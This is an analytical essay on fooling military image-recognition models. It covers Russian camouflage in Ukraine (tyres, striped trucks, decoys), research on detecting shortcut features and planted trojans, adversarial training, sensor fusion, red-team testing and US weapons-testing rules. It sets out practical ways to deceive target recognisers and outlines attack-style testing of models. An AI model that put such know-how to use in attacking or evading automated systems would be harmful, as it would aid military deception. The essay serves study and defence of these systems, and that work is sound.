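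In a 1982 article, the American deception scholar Barton Whaley divided hiding and showing into three types each. The examples and the last column below are not his, and some examples could go in more than one row.

| Type | What the deceiver does | Example | Counterpart against a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Makes the real thing hard to notice | Tank under a net | Covering the target or removing the cue |
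| Repackaging (hiding) | Makes it look like something else | Warship disguised as a merchant ship | Destroyer in a container ship's colours |
| Dazzling (hiding) | Leaves it visible but confuses the observer about it | Dazzle ships | Pattern that lowers the model's confidence |
| Mimicking (showing) | Copies features of something real | Foxer's noise | Object that carries the cue |
| Inventing (showing) | Creates a false thing | Dummy Scud launcher | Realistic dummy |
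| Decoying (showing) | Draws attention away | Flares | Many false alarms at once |

The types describe a deceiver's aims well enough whether the observer is a person or a model, but the same object can belong to different types for different observers. A blue destroyer may be successfully repackaged for a model that relies on hull colour, while a sailor who notices its guns still recognises it as a destroyer.

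How well decoying, Whaley's last type, works depends on the weapon. An early heat-seeking missile can follow only one source, so a flare that draws it away protects the aircraft. A detector that scores every object in an image can still flag the real targets when decoys are present, so decoys can protect those targets only at a later stage, by using up missiles or analysts' time.

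## Field reports from the war in Ukraine, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, Russian forces fighting Ukraine have laid tyres on bombers, painted trucks in stripes and stood uniformed mannequins beside roads. Photographs and videos are good evidence that these measures exist, but their purpose is much less certain, because most of the people who have explained them in public know neither the Russian orders nor the software in Ukrainian weapons. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of their effect on a target recogniser.

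### Tyres on bombers

A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber with tyres on its wings and along the top of its fuselage. The bomber was at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had often attacked. Later pictures show tyres on other aircraft, including an Su-34. Some observers thought the tyres gave a little physical protection.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) supports another explanation. By then, Ukraine had cruise missiles with infrared seekers, and some seekers compare the scene ahead with stored images of targets. A wing covered in tyres might not match the stored image. This would deceive a machine, but not necessarily a trained model, since engineers may have chosen what the seeker compares.

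The main support for this explanation is a September 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. She said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above if there are tyres on its wings. The quoted remark is about how tyres affect models and doesn't establish why Russia used them, though The War Zone's headline presents it as American confirmation of Russia's purpose. It also includes no figures and no account of a missile that missed. Moore may well have known of unpublished tests, since she called the tyres a "classic unclassified example".

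Even if she is right about the models, their difficulty with the tyres doesn't show that they learned a shortcut. The tyres change how the wings look, and wings are part of what makes the object a plane, so a model with no shortcuts might have the same difficulty.

Russia has also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine, with a false sail, at a naval base. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, says such outlines are meant to lure missiles onto empty concrete. Neither RFE/RL nor The War Zone reports that a missile has hit one.

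### Striped trucks

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian supply trucks with bold stripes began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and Kamaz trucks with white paint over dark green, or perhaps partly over black, including on the wheels. Ukraine was then using drones, including the American-made Hornet, to attack trucks far behind the front. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, analysts counted 130 such strikes on supply vehicles in May.

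Russian military bloggers said the stripes painted on trucks were meant to confuse the drones' guidance. In June, RFE/RL asked two experts whether this could work. Geert De Cubber, of Belgium's Military Academy, said the stripes would certainly affect a model's performance if they were missing from its training data. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint makes trucks look unlike the images the classifier was trained on. RFE/RL adds that green paint and the "Z" symbol on Russian vehicles would be obvious cues for a model to learn.

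Stripes might hide a truck from the model because the pattern is unfamiliar or because the green paint is missing, and only the second explanation involves a shortcut. If the model relies on green, then painting a truck plain white or blue should hide it about as well as stripes do. A developer with access to the model could test this by showing it a plain white army truck, or a civilian van with green paint and a "Z". Nobody appears to have published such a test.

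Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory restated his view that month in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), which says that experts "confirm" the stripes can confuse optical systems. "Confirm" is too strong a word for remarks about how classifiers behave in general.

Russia probably had to guess at a suitable pattern. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces took a captured Hornet apart but did not get the software that makes it work. The drone's developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report based on an article in *The Telegraph*. Russian forces would at least know what their own vehicles look like in Ukrainian video.

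RFE/RL also noticed a truck with a swirling black-and-white pattern, but this is poor evidence that Russia was reacting to a retrained model. RFE/RL suggested that Russia might already be changing its designs, but Newdick had described both patterns on 1 June, within days of the first photographs. Two groups of painters could have produced them at the same time.

There is no good evidence of how long retraining takes either. Humphreys says that developers would need thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that Russia could then change the paint, but he doesn't say how long retraining would take. In her 2024 remarks about tyres, Moore mentioned six months, but only as a hypothetical delay to support her argument that soldiers should themselves be able to label new images and have a model retrained. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL only that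 Ukraine was continuously adapting.

### Doubts about the stripes

Several commentators think the paint is useless. According to UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"*, the Ukrainian military news site Defense Express said that a pattern invented to disrupt naval rangefinding makes no sense against machine vision. But a pattern designed for another purpose could still confuse a model.

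Russian bloggers were also critical. One channel, quoted in iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony*, joked that the stripes would help only if the trucks drove among a herd of zebras. Another doubted that stripes would disrupt a correlation tracker, a program that follows the same patch of an image from one frame to the next. That objection concerns the last seconds of an attack, whereas Newdick supposes that the paint is for the earlier stage, when the drone is still searching. The stripes could keep a model from flagging a truck and still give the tracker a very distinct patch to follow once someone has selected the truck.

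Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, points out in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana, that paint would do very little against a thermal sensor. This is a good objection in general, but it may not apply to most Hornets. In *American Hornet*, Shumlianskyi (2026) draws on Russian studies of wreckage to describe two daytime cameras, and mentions a thermal camera only as an experiment that Russians have reported.

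Drone crews are best placed to know whether the paint works, but they have said little about it. Okunev (2026) spent several days with a Hornet crew for *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. One operator, call sign Malina, said the crew welcomed the painting and that the Russians should keep doing it. He gave no figures, and if the paint did work, he would have reason to mock it so that the Russians would stop using it.

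No published report seems to document a strike on a striped truck or a drone overlooking one, and a few videos wouldn't show whether the stripes work. Suppose 5% of the trucks on these roads had stripes. If the paint did nothing, six or seven of 130 strikes in a month would be on striped trucks. If it halved a truck's risk, there would be about three. But there is an 11% chance of three or fewer even if the paint has no effect, so a complete record of one month might not be enough to tell. The public record is incomplete, and drone units have little reason to publish footage of a truck they missed.

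### Whether Hornets choose their own targets

How much a model's mistake matters depends on what the drone does without its operator. Khomenko headlined a report on footage from April 2026 *Ukraine's "Hornet" Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*, but Brave1's spokesman says that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human". Shumlianskyi reports that the operator sees prompts naming the types of target detected and decides which to attack. According to Okunev, the operator confirms a target and places a cursor over it, and the drone then guides itself to the vehicle.

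In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, a June 2026 interview in The War Zone, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps says that AI can recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator, which lets a unit launch several drones at once. His corps' policy is that only the operator should make the decision, but he also says that a person "usually" makes it and that the process can run without a person if necessary.

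These accounts mostly agree on what the drone can do, but they differ on whether crews ever let it attack without approval. Saying that crews "usually" approve attacks leaves room for exceptions, and outsiders can't check because they don't have the units' records. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) reports that, according to Russian bloggers, a model they call the Hornet-2 identifies targets independently. But a person under attack sees the drone arrive and can't tell what its operator did.

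As in RAND's scenario, an operator who waits for the model's prompts can reject a dummy it flags but may never look at a striped truck it misses.

### Fooling a machine and alerting a person

Black and white stripes stand out more against fields and trees than ordinary dark green paint does, so a person watching the drone's video is more likely to notice a striped truck. Newdick concludes that the stripes are useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a camera.

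How much striped paint protects a truck depends heavily on the operator's attention. In an invented example, suppose the model flags 90% of green trucks and 40% of striped ones, while an operator watching the video notices 50% of green trucks and 90% of striped ones. If the two miss trucks independently, a green truck has a 5% chance (0.1 × 0.5) of escaping both, and a striped truck has a 6% chance (0.6 × 0.1). The paint more than halves the model's detection rate but raises the truck's chance of escaping by only one percentage point.

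If one operator supervises four drones and can watch each only a quarter of the time, the chance of escape rises to about 9% for a green truck and 47% for a striped one. RFE/RL reports that the Hornet's design could allow one person to oversee several drones. Stripes would become more useful as crews rely more on the model.

The stripes would become less useful once the model had learned them. Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Such a model would have a new shortcut, and Russia could paint stripes on wrecks to draw fire. Civilian drivers with boldly patterned lorries would also be in danger, since military and civilian vehicles share these roads.

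### Mannequins and dummy weapons

In November 2026, the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a 12-second video of what it said were fake Russian firing positions. UNN describes photographs of pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniforms and helmets beside mock machine guns. The decoys resemble the mobile groups that Russia uses to shoot down drones. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* (2026) reports that the channel also described mannequins in roadside shelters and dugouts, but relied on further tips for these.

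UNN says the mannequins are probably a response to drones with machine vision, but this is a guess, and UNN says there are no reliable data on their effect. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* reports that Russian troops were already using mannequins in 2024, probably against FPV drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video. The roadside mannequins could also be meant to fool human pilots, or to make drone crews avoid a stretch of road that looks well defended. Even if a model did classify a mannequin in uniform as a soldier, that would not be evidence of a learned shortcut, because people would see a soldier too.

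The case from December 2026 is clearer because Ukrainian soldiers explained how they thought the trick worked. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes a dummy mobile launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found and filmed. After Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the weapon responsible. The Russians leave a dummy in plain view near the real firing position so that the operators find it first and stop looking. The brigade said that in another case the Russians camouflaged a damaged tank to look like the one that had fired, and hid the working tank in a shelter nearby.

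This deception exploits what people expect to find. A detector that scores every object separately would still score the remaining objects after finding the first launcher. The brigade could publish videos only of dummies it had recognised, so the videos don't show how often the deception succeeds.

Ukraine also uses decoys, and some have reportedly been hit. The steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had supplied 250 replicas of guns and radars. According to Berliner Zeitung, Mykola Oleshchuk, then head of Ukraine's air force, later said that Russian missiles had struck dummy Patriot air-defence systems and dummy aircraft. A Russian Lancet drone hit a dummy Leopard 2A6 tank in the Sumy region, according to Novyny Donbasu's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті*. These reports are evidence that dummies can draw fire, though Oleshchuk had an interest in saying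 so. They don't establish that a model chose any of the targets, and a success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many decoys Russia ignored.

### Decoy drones and air defence

Russia's largest reported use of decoys is in the air. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed drones that Russia has mixed into its attacks since 2024, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source and gives a small drone a much stronger echo. The echo is close enough to that of an armed Shahed or Geran drone for air defences to treat the decoy as a threat.

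Maurin cites media reports that half the drones in these attacks were decoys. At that share, a defender who fires at everything wastes half the shots. He says a decoy costs less than $10,000 and a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. A $500,000 missile fired at a $10,000 decoy costs the defender 50 times what the decoy cost Russia. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, a quarter of that decoy's price, so decoys can lose their economic advantage when the defender switches to a cheaper weapon.

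Maurin says the imbalance explains why Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors. It was probably one reason, but armed Shaheds also cost far less than most Western missiles, so Ukraine would have wanted cheap interceptors even without decoys.

The lens reproduces the radar signature that defenders use to recognise an armed drone, much as Foxer reproduced the noise that attracted torpedoes. But the deception targets the whole air defence system, including its radars, crews and stocks of missiles. It would work on people reading a radar screen, and Maurin's account does not show that it exploits a trained model.

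### Maurin's proposal to deceive the classifier

In January 2025, Édouard Maurin was serving in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and his unit did not know who held a certain trench. He knew the Russians were listening to his unit's radio, so he pretended to call for help from inside the trench. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone filmed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. This showed that the Russians held the position.

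Maurin argues in *War on the Rocks* (October 2026) that armies should now aim deception at automated sensing and classification as well as at the enemy commander. Sensors make it very hard to move unseen, so he wants forces to combine real movements with decoys and false signals, coordinated from small units up to corps. He proposes judging a deception by whether the enemy spends more engaging a decoy than the decoy cost, and by whether the deceiver gains more freedom to act.

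The soldiers at the trench were people reacting to a radio call, and he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He also accepts that a model trained on confirmed examples of a false signature will learn to label it, so a decoy may work only the first time the enemy encounters it.

Maurin founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and he discloses this financial interest. His claim that even a failed decoy uses up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity therefore deserves scrutiny. An analyst may need a minute to reject a dummy, but a detector can usually score one more object in a fraction of a second. A failed decoy can also help the enemy by supplying new training images or drawing attention to real equipment nearby.

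## Trials of ways to find shortcuts first or to blunt their use

A shortcut is most dangerous when an opponent knows about it and the model's owner doesn't. Owners can try to find it first by examining the model or attacking it as an enemy would. They can also limit the damage from shortcuts they haven't found by varying the training images, combining sensors or retraining quickly after a deception. Researchers have tried most of these methods on civilian models, and several work only if somebody already suspects which cue the model relies on.

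### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Researchers can test a detection method by training a model to rely on a shortcut they choose and then checking whether the method reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

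They first checked that each network had really learned the shortcut. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had put in some other class, added the cue, and counted how often the answer changed to the class that went with it:

S = P[ D(x with the cue) = c, given that D(x) ≠ c ]

Here D(x) is the network's answer for image x and c is the class with the planted cue. If c is "warship" and the cue is grey paint, S is the success rate of a decoy made by painting an ordinary ship grey. A network counted as faulty if S was above 0.85 for any of the cues, and as sound if S was below 0.1 for all of them.

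Adebayo and colleagues then tried three kinds of explanation method. Attribution methods produce a heat map of the pixels that most affected an answer. A concept method measures how much the answer depends on a feature the tester defines, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

When the tester asked about the three planted cues, the concept method revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the tester asked only about ordinary concepts, it revealed none of the three.

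The heat maps highlighted the tag in both faulty and sound networks. The researchers scored each map's similarity to the ideal map for a network that relied on the tag alone, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. On the dog photographs, faulty networks scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the attribution method, and sound networks scored between 0.73 and 0.81. With the simplest method, the sound network's maps matched the ideal better (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71), so a tester who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it.

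Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on images without the cue, to represent a tester who never comes across it. They conclude that the maps would not have revealed the tag or the stripes. But on the hand X-rays with the planted tag, three of the four attribution methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps from faulty and sound networks did differ. However, a tester normally has no sound network to compare with, and two sound networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for the same situation, and according to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts.

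The most useful part of the study here is a trial with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
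|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept method rejected the faulty model. "Ineffective" is slightly too strong a summary, though, because the explanations did make people more hesitant. Without a warning, people who saw a heat map or the concept method gave the faulty model a 3 and the sound model a 4, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. A developer with a deadline could still easily release a model rated 3.

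These planted shortcuts were also very strong, since adding the cue changed at least 85% of the answers. A real recogniser that uses mud as one cue among several would probably be harder to diagnose.

### Cues that a heat map can't separate

A heat map might still help to show when a model relies on the ground, because the ground and the vehicle occupy different parts of the picture. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, uses this separation to test vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches. Kang removes the patches one at a time to see which ones matter. If the important patches lie outside the box around the object, the model is probably using a shortcut. In large tests on ImageNet, models with the same design differed substantially in their reliance on such cues depending on how they were trained.

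Removing one patch at a time could miss a cue that fills much of the picture. If grass surrounds a tank, removing a single patch of it leaves almost all of the grass for the model to use. The masking tests on radar images avoided this problem by removing the whole background at once.

Hull colour is harder still, because a grey destroyer's paint and outline occupy the same pixels. A heat map that covers the ship looks right whichever of the two the model has learned. People can't see some cues at all. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) concerns traces that a camera leaves in its pictures, which vision models can pick up. A recogniser could learn such a cue if most of its pictures of enemy tanks came from one camera and most of its other pictures from another. An opponent would find this cue difficult to exploit because it doesn't control its enemy's cameras, but the recogniser might lose accuracy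 after its owner bought new ones.

### Looking for shortcuts inside the model

Other methods examine the features a model has learned internally. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Single entries are usually easier to interpret than the raw numbers. *BlueGlass* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in images. For each entry, a person looked at the 64 detected objects that activated it most and tried to name what they shared. One entry responded strongly to regions containing hands, which *BlueGlass* classes as a spurious cue.

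A great advantage of this method is that the tester doesn't have to think of hands beforehand. But an entry that responds to hands may have little effect on the detector's output. To find out, the tester has to switch the entry off, or add hands to pictures, and see whether the detections change. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the same tool to an aircraft classifier, cites earlier work on the need for controlled interventions like these as well as inspection of examples.

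*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to find shortcuts without a human inspector. It maps the links between concepts inside a vision transformer and picks out concepts that the model relies on but that would rarely appear with the class in an unbiased setting. Its examples are freight cars and hummingbirds, two classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found shortcuts in 2022. These are sensible first tests, but they don't show that the method would find an unreported shortcut. It may also be hard to say what an unbiased setting would look like for a new tank that foreigners have photographed only on parade.

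Nobody knows how many shortcuts a model has picked up naturally, so a developer can't work out what share of them a search method finds. Neuhaus and colleagues listed 322 in ImageNet classifiers, but the total could be 400 or 4,000. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) used planted faults to assess tools that build images meant to reveal what a model has learned. Such a tool starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the activity of one of the model's features or the score of one class. A person then studies the result for clues. The planted faults were trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model give the answer an attacker chose.

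Building images has an advantage over searching a collection, because the cue may not appear in any picture the tester has. But a trojan is designed to control the model's answer, while a natural shortcut usually influences it alongside sounder features. A tool that succeeds with trojans will therefore probably do less well with shortcuts.

A tester who already suspects a particular cue doesn't need these tools. The tester can add the cue to ordinary objects and measure S directly, then remove it from real targets and count the misses. Both tests are needed because, as with the bird feeders, a cue may cause one kind of error and not the other. With 200 images per test, each rate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.85. Testing twenty cues would take 8,000 runs of the model, which requires very little computing, and most of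 the work would be editing the images convincingly.

### Changing the backgrounds in training

A developer who suspects the ground can paste vehicles onto other backgrounds before training the model. The mathematics in the opening section gives a rough idea of how many images need it. In the example there, the mud had a strength (the average product of label and feature) of 0.90 and the gun had 0.80. Suppose the developer gives a share s of the images a background chosen at random. In those images, mud agrees with the label only half the time, so its strength falls to

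0.90 × (1 − s)

The gun becomes a stronger feature than the mud once more than about 11% of the backgrounds are randomized. With half of them randomized, the mud still has a strength of 0.45, so using it still lowers the training loss. That benefit disappears only when every background is random. The calculation applies to the simplest loss at the start of training, and a real network may still rely more on the mud if it is easier to extract.

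The images without targets must also get new backgrounds. If the developer pastes only the tanks onto new backgrounds, the cut edges around them will predict the label perfectly and give the model a new shortcut.

Each type of vehicle needs to appear on the same patches of ground as the others, which the developers could arrange by having the drivers swap parking places between flights. Imaging the vehicles in more places isn't enough by itself, since vehicles and backgrounds were still correlated in ATRNet-STAR, which had five scenes.

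Cropping the image to the vehicle is the simplest remedy tried on radar data. In Shaya's test with new scenes, cropping lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the scenes the network had trained on and raised it by 8 in the new ones. On those figures, cropping improves overall accuracy if more than roughly a fifth of the images in use come from new scenes. An army that expects to fight abroad should easily exceed that share. But accuracy in the new scenes was still poor, and a working system has to find the vehicle before it can crop the image.

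Swapping and cropping do not stop a model from relying on paint colour. The developer could similarly recolour the vehicles in the training images, but only after recognising colour as a possible shortcut.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is supposed to protect a model against computed patterns. At each step, a program searches for the change to a training image that does most to increase the model's error, within fixed limits, and the developer's algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the changed image right. In the notation of the theory section, it tries to make

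E[ max ℓ(x′) over all x′ in T(x) ]

as small as possible, where T(x) is the set of changes that the developer allows in training. An opponent chooses from A(x), the changes that it can afford to make. The training is directly useful only where the two sets overlap.

The small pixel changes used in adversarial training often overlap very little with the changes an opponent can make with paint. A common limit lets each colour value in a pixel move by 8 levels out of 256. Turning a mid-grey hull blue might require a shift of 88 levels, eleven times the limit, so the repainted destroyer would be far outside anything the model was trained on. The training could even strengthen a colour shortcut. Changes of 8 levels can blur a thin gun barrel into the sea behind it but can't disguise the colour of a whole hull, so a model trained to withstand them may come to depend more on hull colour. Nobody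 seems to have measured this on ships, but it would fit Jacobsen's 2019 finding that this kind of training can backfire.

Developers can widen the set of allowed changes to include repainting, nets or new terrain. This is probably worth doing, because it better prepares the model for the disguises they have listed. But an opponent needs only one disguise that isn't on the list. Nguyen and colleagues kept fooling the digit classifier despite retraining, which suggests that completing such a list can take a long time.

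### Combining sensors

RAND's researchers argue that combining sensors reduces the risk from computed patterns because an opponent has to deceive every sensor at once. The Dutch TNO experiment supports this for patterns laid over video, since a pattern computed for one sensor was much less effective against another.

The protection a second sensor gives also depends on how the system combines the two sensors' reports. Suppose a camera model misses 70% of repainted warships and accepts 80% of decoys painted to fool it, while a thermal model misses 10% of the warships and accepts 5% of the decoys. If the two models err independently, the results are as follows.

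| Rule | Repainted warships missed | Decoys reported |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 70% | 80% |
| Report if either model finds a target | 7% | 81% |
| Report only if both find a target | 73% | 4% |

Each rule defends well against one kind of deception but makes the other slightly more effective. A navy that most fears missing a warship would choose the "either" rule, and its enemy would then do better to build decoys. The navy could avoid the choice by sending every disagreement to an analyst, if it had enough analysts. In this example, they would have to look at 66% of the repainted warships and 77% of the decoys.

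Some systems instead use a single model that takes in data from both the camera and the thermal sensor and learns how much weight to give each. If hull colour predicts the label almost perfectly in training, the model may learn to rely on the camera and give the thermal image little weight. The thermal sensor would then provide little protection despite its added cost.

Two sensors can also fail together, because the models for both may learn the same shortcut from ground that both can see. This is more likely if the developers recorded both sensors on the same days at the same test range, because accidental links between a vehicle and its surroundings then appear in both sets of images. The opponent can also affect both sensors with one measure, such as parking inside a barn. Many systems use a wide-view sensor, such as radar, to decide where to point a more precise one, such as a camera.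 If the radar misses a vehicle, the camera never turns towards it, so the system works like the "both" rule even if its designers intended otherwise.

For these reasons, RAND's argument is stronger for computed patterns than for shortcuts. Nobody can print one pattern that works against both a camera and a radar, but an army can change what both sensors record by moving a tank off the grass.

### Noticing a deception and retraining

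The RAND researchers also think a deception is often trivial to patch once the owner has detected it. They may well be right, but detecting it is harder, because the system reports nothing when it misses a target.

A model's owner can find misses by checking some of the images in which the model found nothing. Suppose a recogniser examines 10,000 scenes a day, 100 of which contain a vehicle, and new paint raises its miss rate from 2.4% to 70%. Ignoring false alarms, the 9,970 scenes without a report now include 70 with a missed vehicle. An analyst who checks 200 of these scenes at random has about a 76% chance of finding at least one missed vehicle, compared with about 5% before the repainting. Checking roughly 2% of the images each day would therefore usually reveal the problem within a day or two.

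This works only if the analyst can see what the model can't, so it would reveal striped trucks but not trucks under a good net. The images must also reach someone, so it can't be used with a drone that searches alone and sends nothing back. A fall in the number of reports is a weaker warning, because the enemy may have moved its vehicles elsewhere.

A model's owner may learn of a change in a target's appearance from outside sources before the model fails on it. Photographs on social media drew attention to Russia's striped trucks, and a navy that repaints its ships in harbour can expect satellites to see it. The owner then has time to test the model on the new appearance before it matters.

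Official evidence about monitoring is discouraging, though thin. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, including some projects that identify targets automatically. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and monitoring plans may exist that the officials didn't know about. The Pentagon's own guidelines encourage such monitoring, but the office that teaches staff about them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

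After noticing the problem, the owner still has to collect images, retrain the model, test it and distribute it. RAND's estimate of hours covers only distribution, and its estimate of days or weeks for developing a fix has to cover the other steps. The new version needs testing because a fix can create a new shortcut, such as relying on bold stripes, and the developers would need new images of civilian traffic to detect it.

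### Testing by hostile teams

A red team tries to defeat a model before an enemy does. To find shortcuts, it could start with the inexpensive digital tests described above, trying large areas and plain colours first, and then repeat the successful ones outdoors. Painting one lorry in five colours and filming it on four kinds of ground would take perhaps a week, and would separate the effect of the paint from the effect of the ground. No field report from Ukraine has separated the two.

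The team should have the model and the training images, even though an enemy probably wouldn't. If a team with this access fails, a less informed enemy will probably fail too, whereas a team without it may fail only because it guessed badly. The study by Adebayo and colleagues also supports giving the team access, because people were better at recognising a faulty model when they knew what kind of fault to look for.

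A team's failure to fool the model doesn't put a statistical limit on an enemy's success rate, as failures in random trials would. If a team tries 30 disguises and none works, the 3/n rule's limit of 10% doesn't apply, because the enemy won't choose its disguise at random from the team's list.

The DARPA-funded GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) developed defences and released software for testing them. SABER, a later DARPA programme, aims to build teams that attack military AI systems under realistic conditions. The most useful result SABER could publish is a comparison of how often its teams defeat a fielded recogniser and a human observer using the same paint, nets or change of ground.

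The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) already requires something close to a hostile test. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Testing must give sufficient confidence that these weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons that use AI must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Repainting a ship is a realistic and practicable countermeasure, so a high score on held-out photographs of grey warships shouldn't satisfy the testing requirement.

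The word "adaptive" makes the requirement more demanding, because testers have to imitate an enemy that learns. Instead of trying a fixed list of disguises, they need to see the results, change the disguises and try again, including after each retraining.

Other provisions affect how quickly a model can be fixed. The armed services must test any change they make to a weapon after its initial operational tests, including a retrained model. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. If the algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures later change so much that the weapon falls outside what they approved, it must go through that review again. A small patch would probably not require this, but a new model built to handle a new kind of deception might. The rule is a sensible precaution against hasty changes, but it can also delay a fix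 while the enemy's camouflage still works.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover a recogniser that searches reconnaissance video for analysts. But a miss by that recogniser can protect an enemy tank just as well as a miss by a weapon. The directive also requires technology that relevant staff can audit and explain. A contractor might try to meet this requirement with heat maps, which Adebayo and colleagues found to be a poor guide to unknown shortcuts.

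The directive's current version appears to date from 25 January 2023, when it replaced the 2012 original. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also gives January 2023 as the latest update. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still treated the update as pending on 24 July. The deadline passed in September, and the press does not seem to have reported a new version by early December.

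The memorandum could weaken or strengthen the new text. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which might mean shorter tests. It also requires AI systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and it plans an AI test range if Congress funds it. It mentions joint exercises in which teams attack AI systems, but these are part of a programme with private companies to secure American AI technology, including against attempts to copy models. Such teams would not necessarily test whether camouflage can fool a targeting model.
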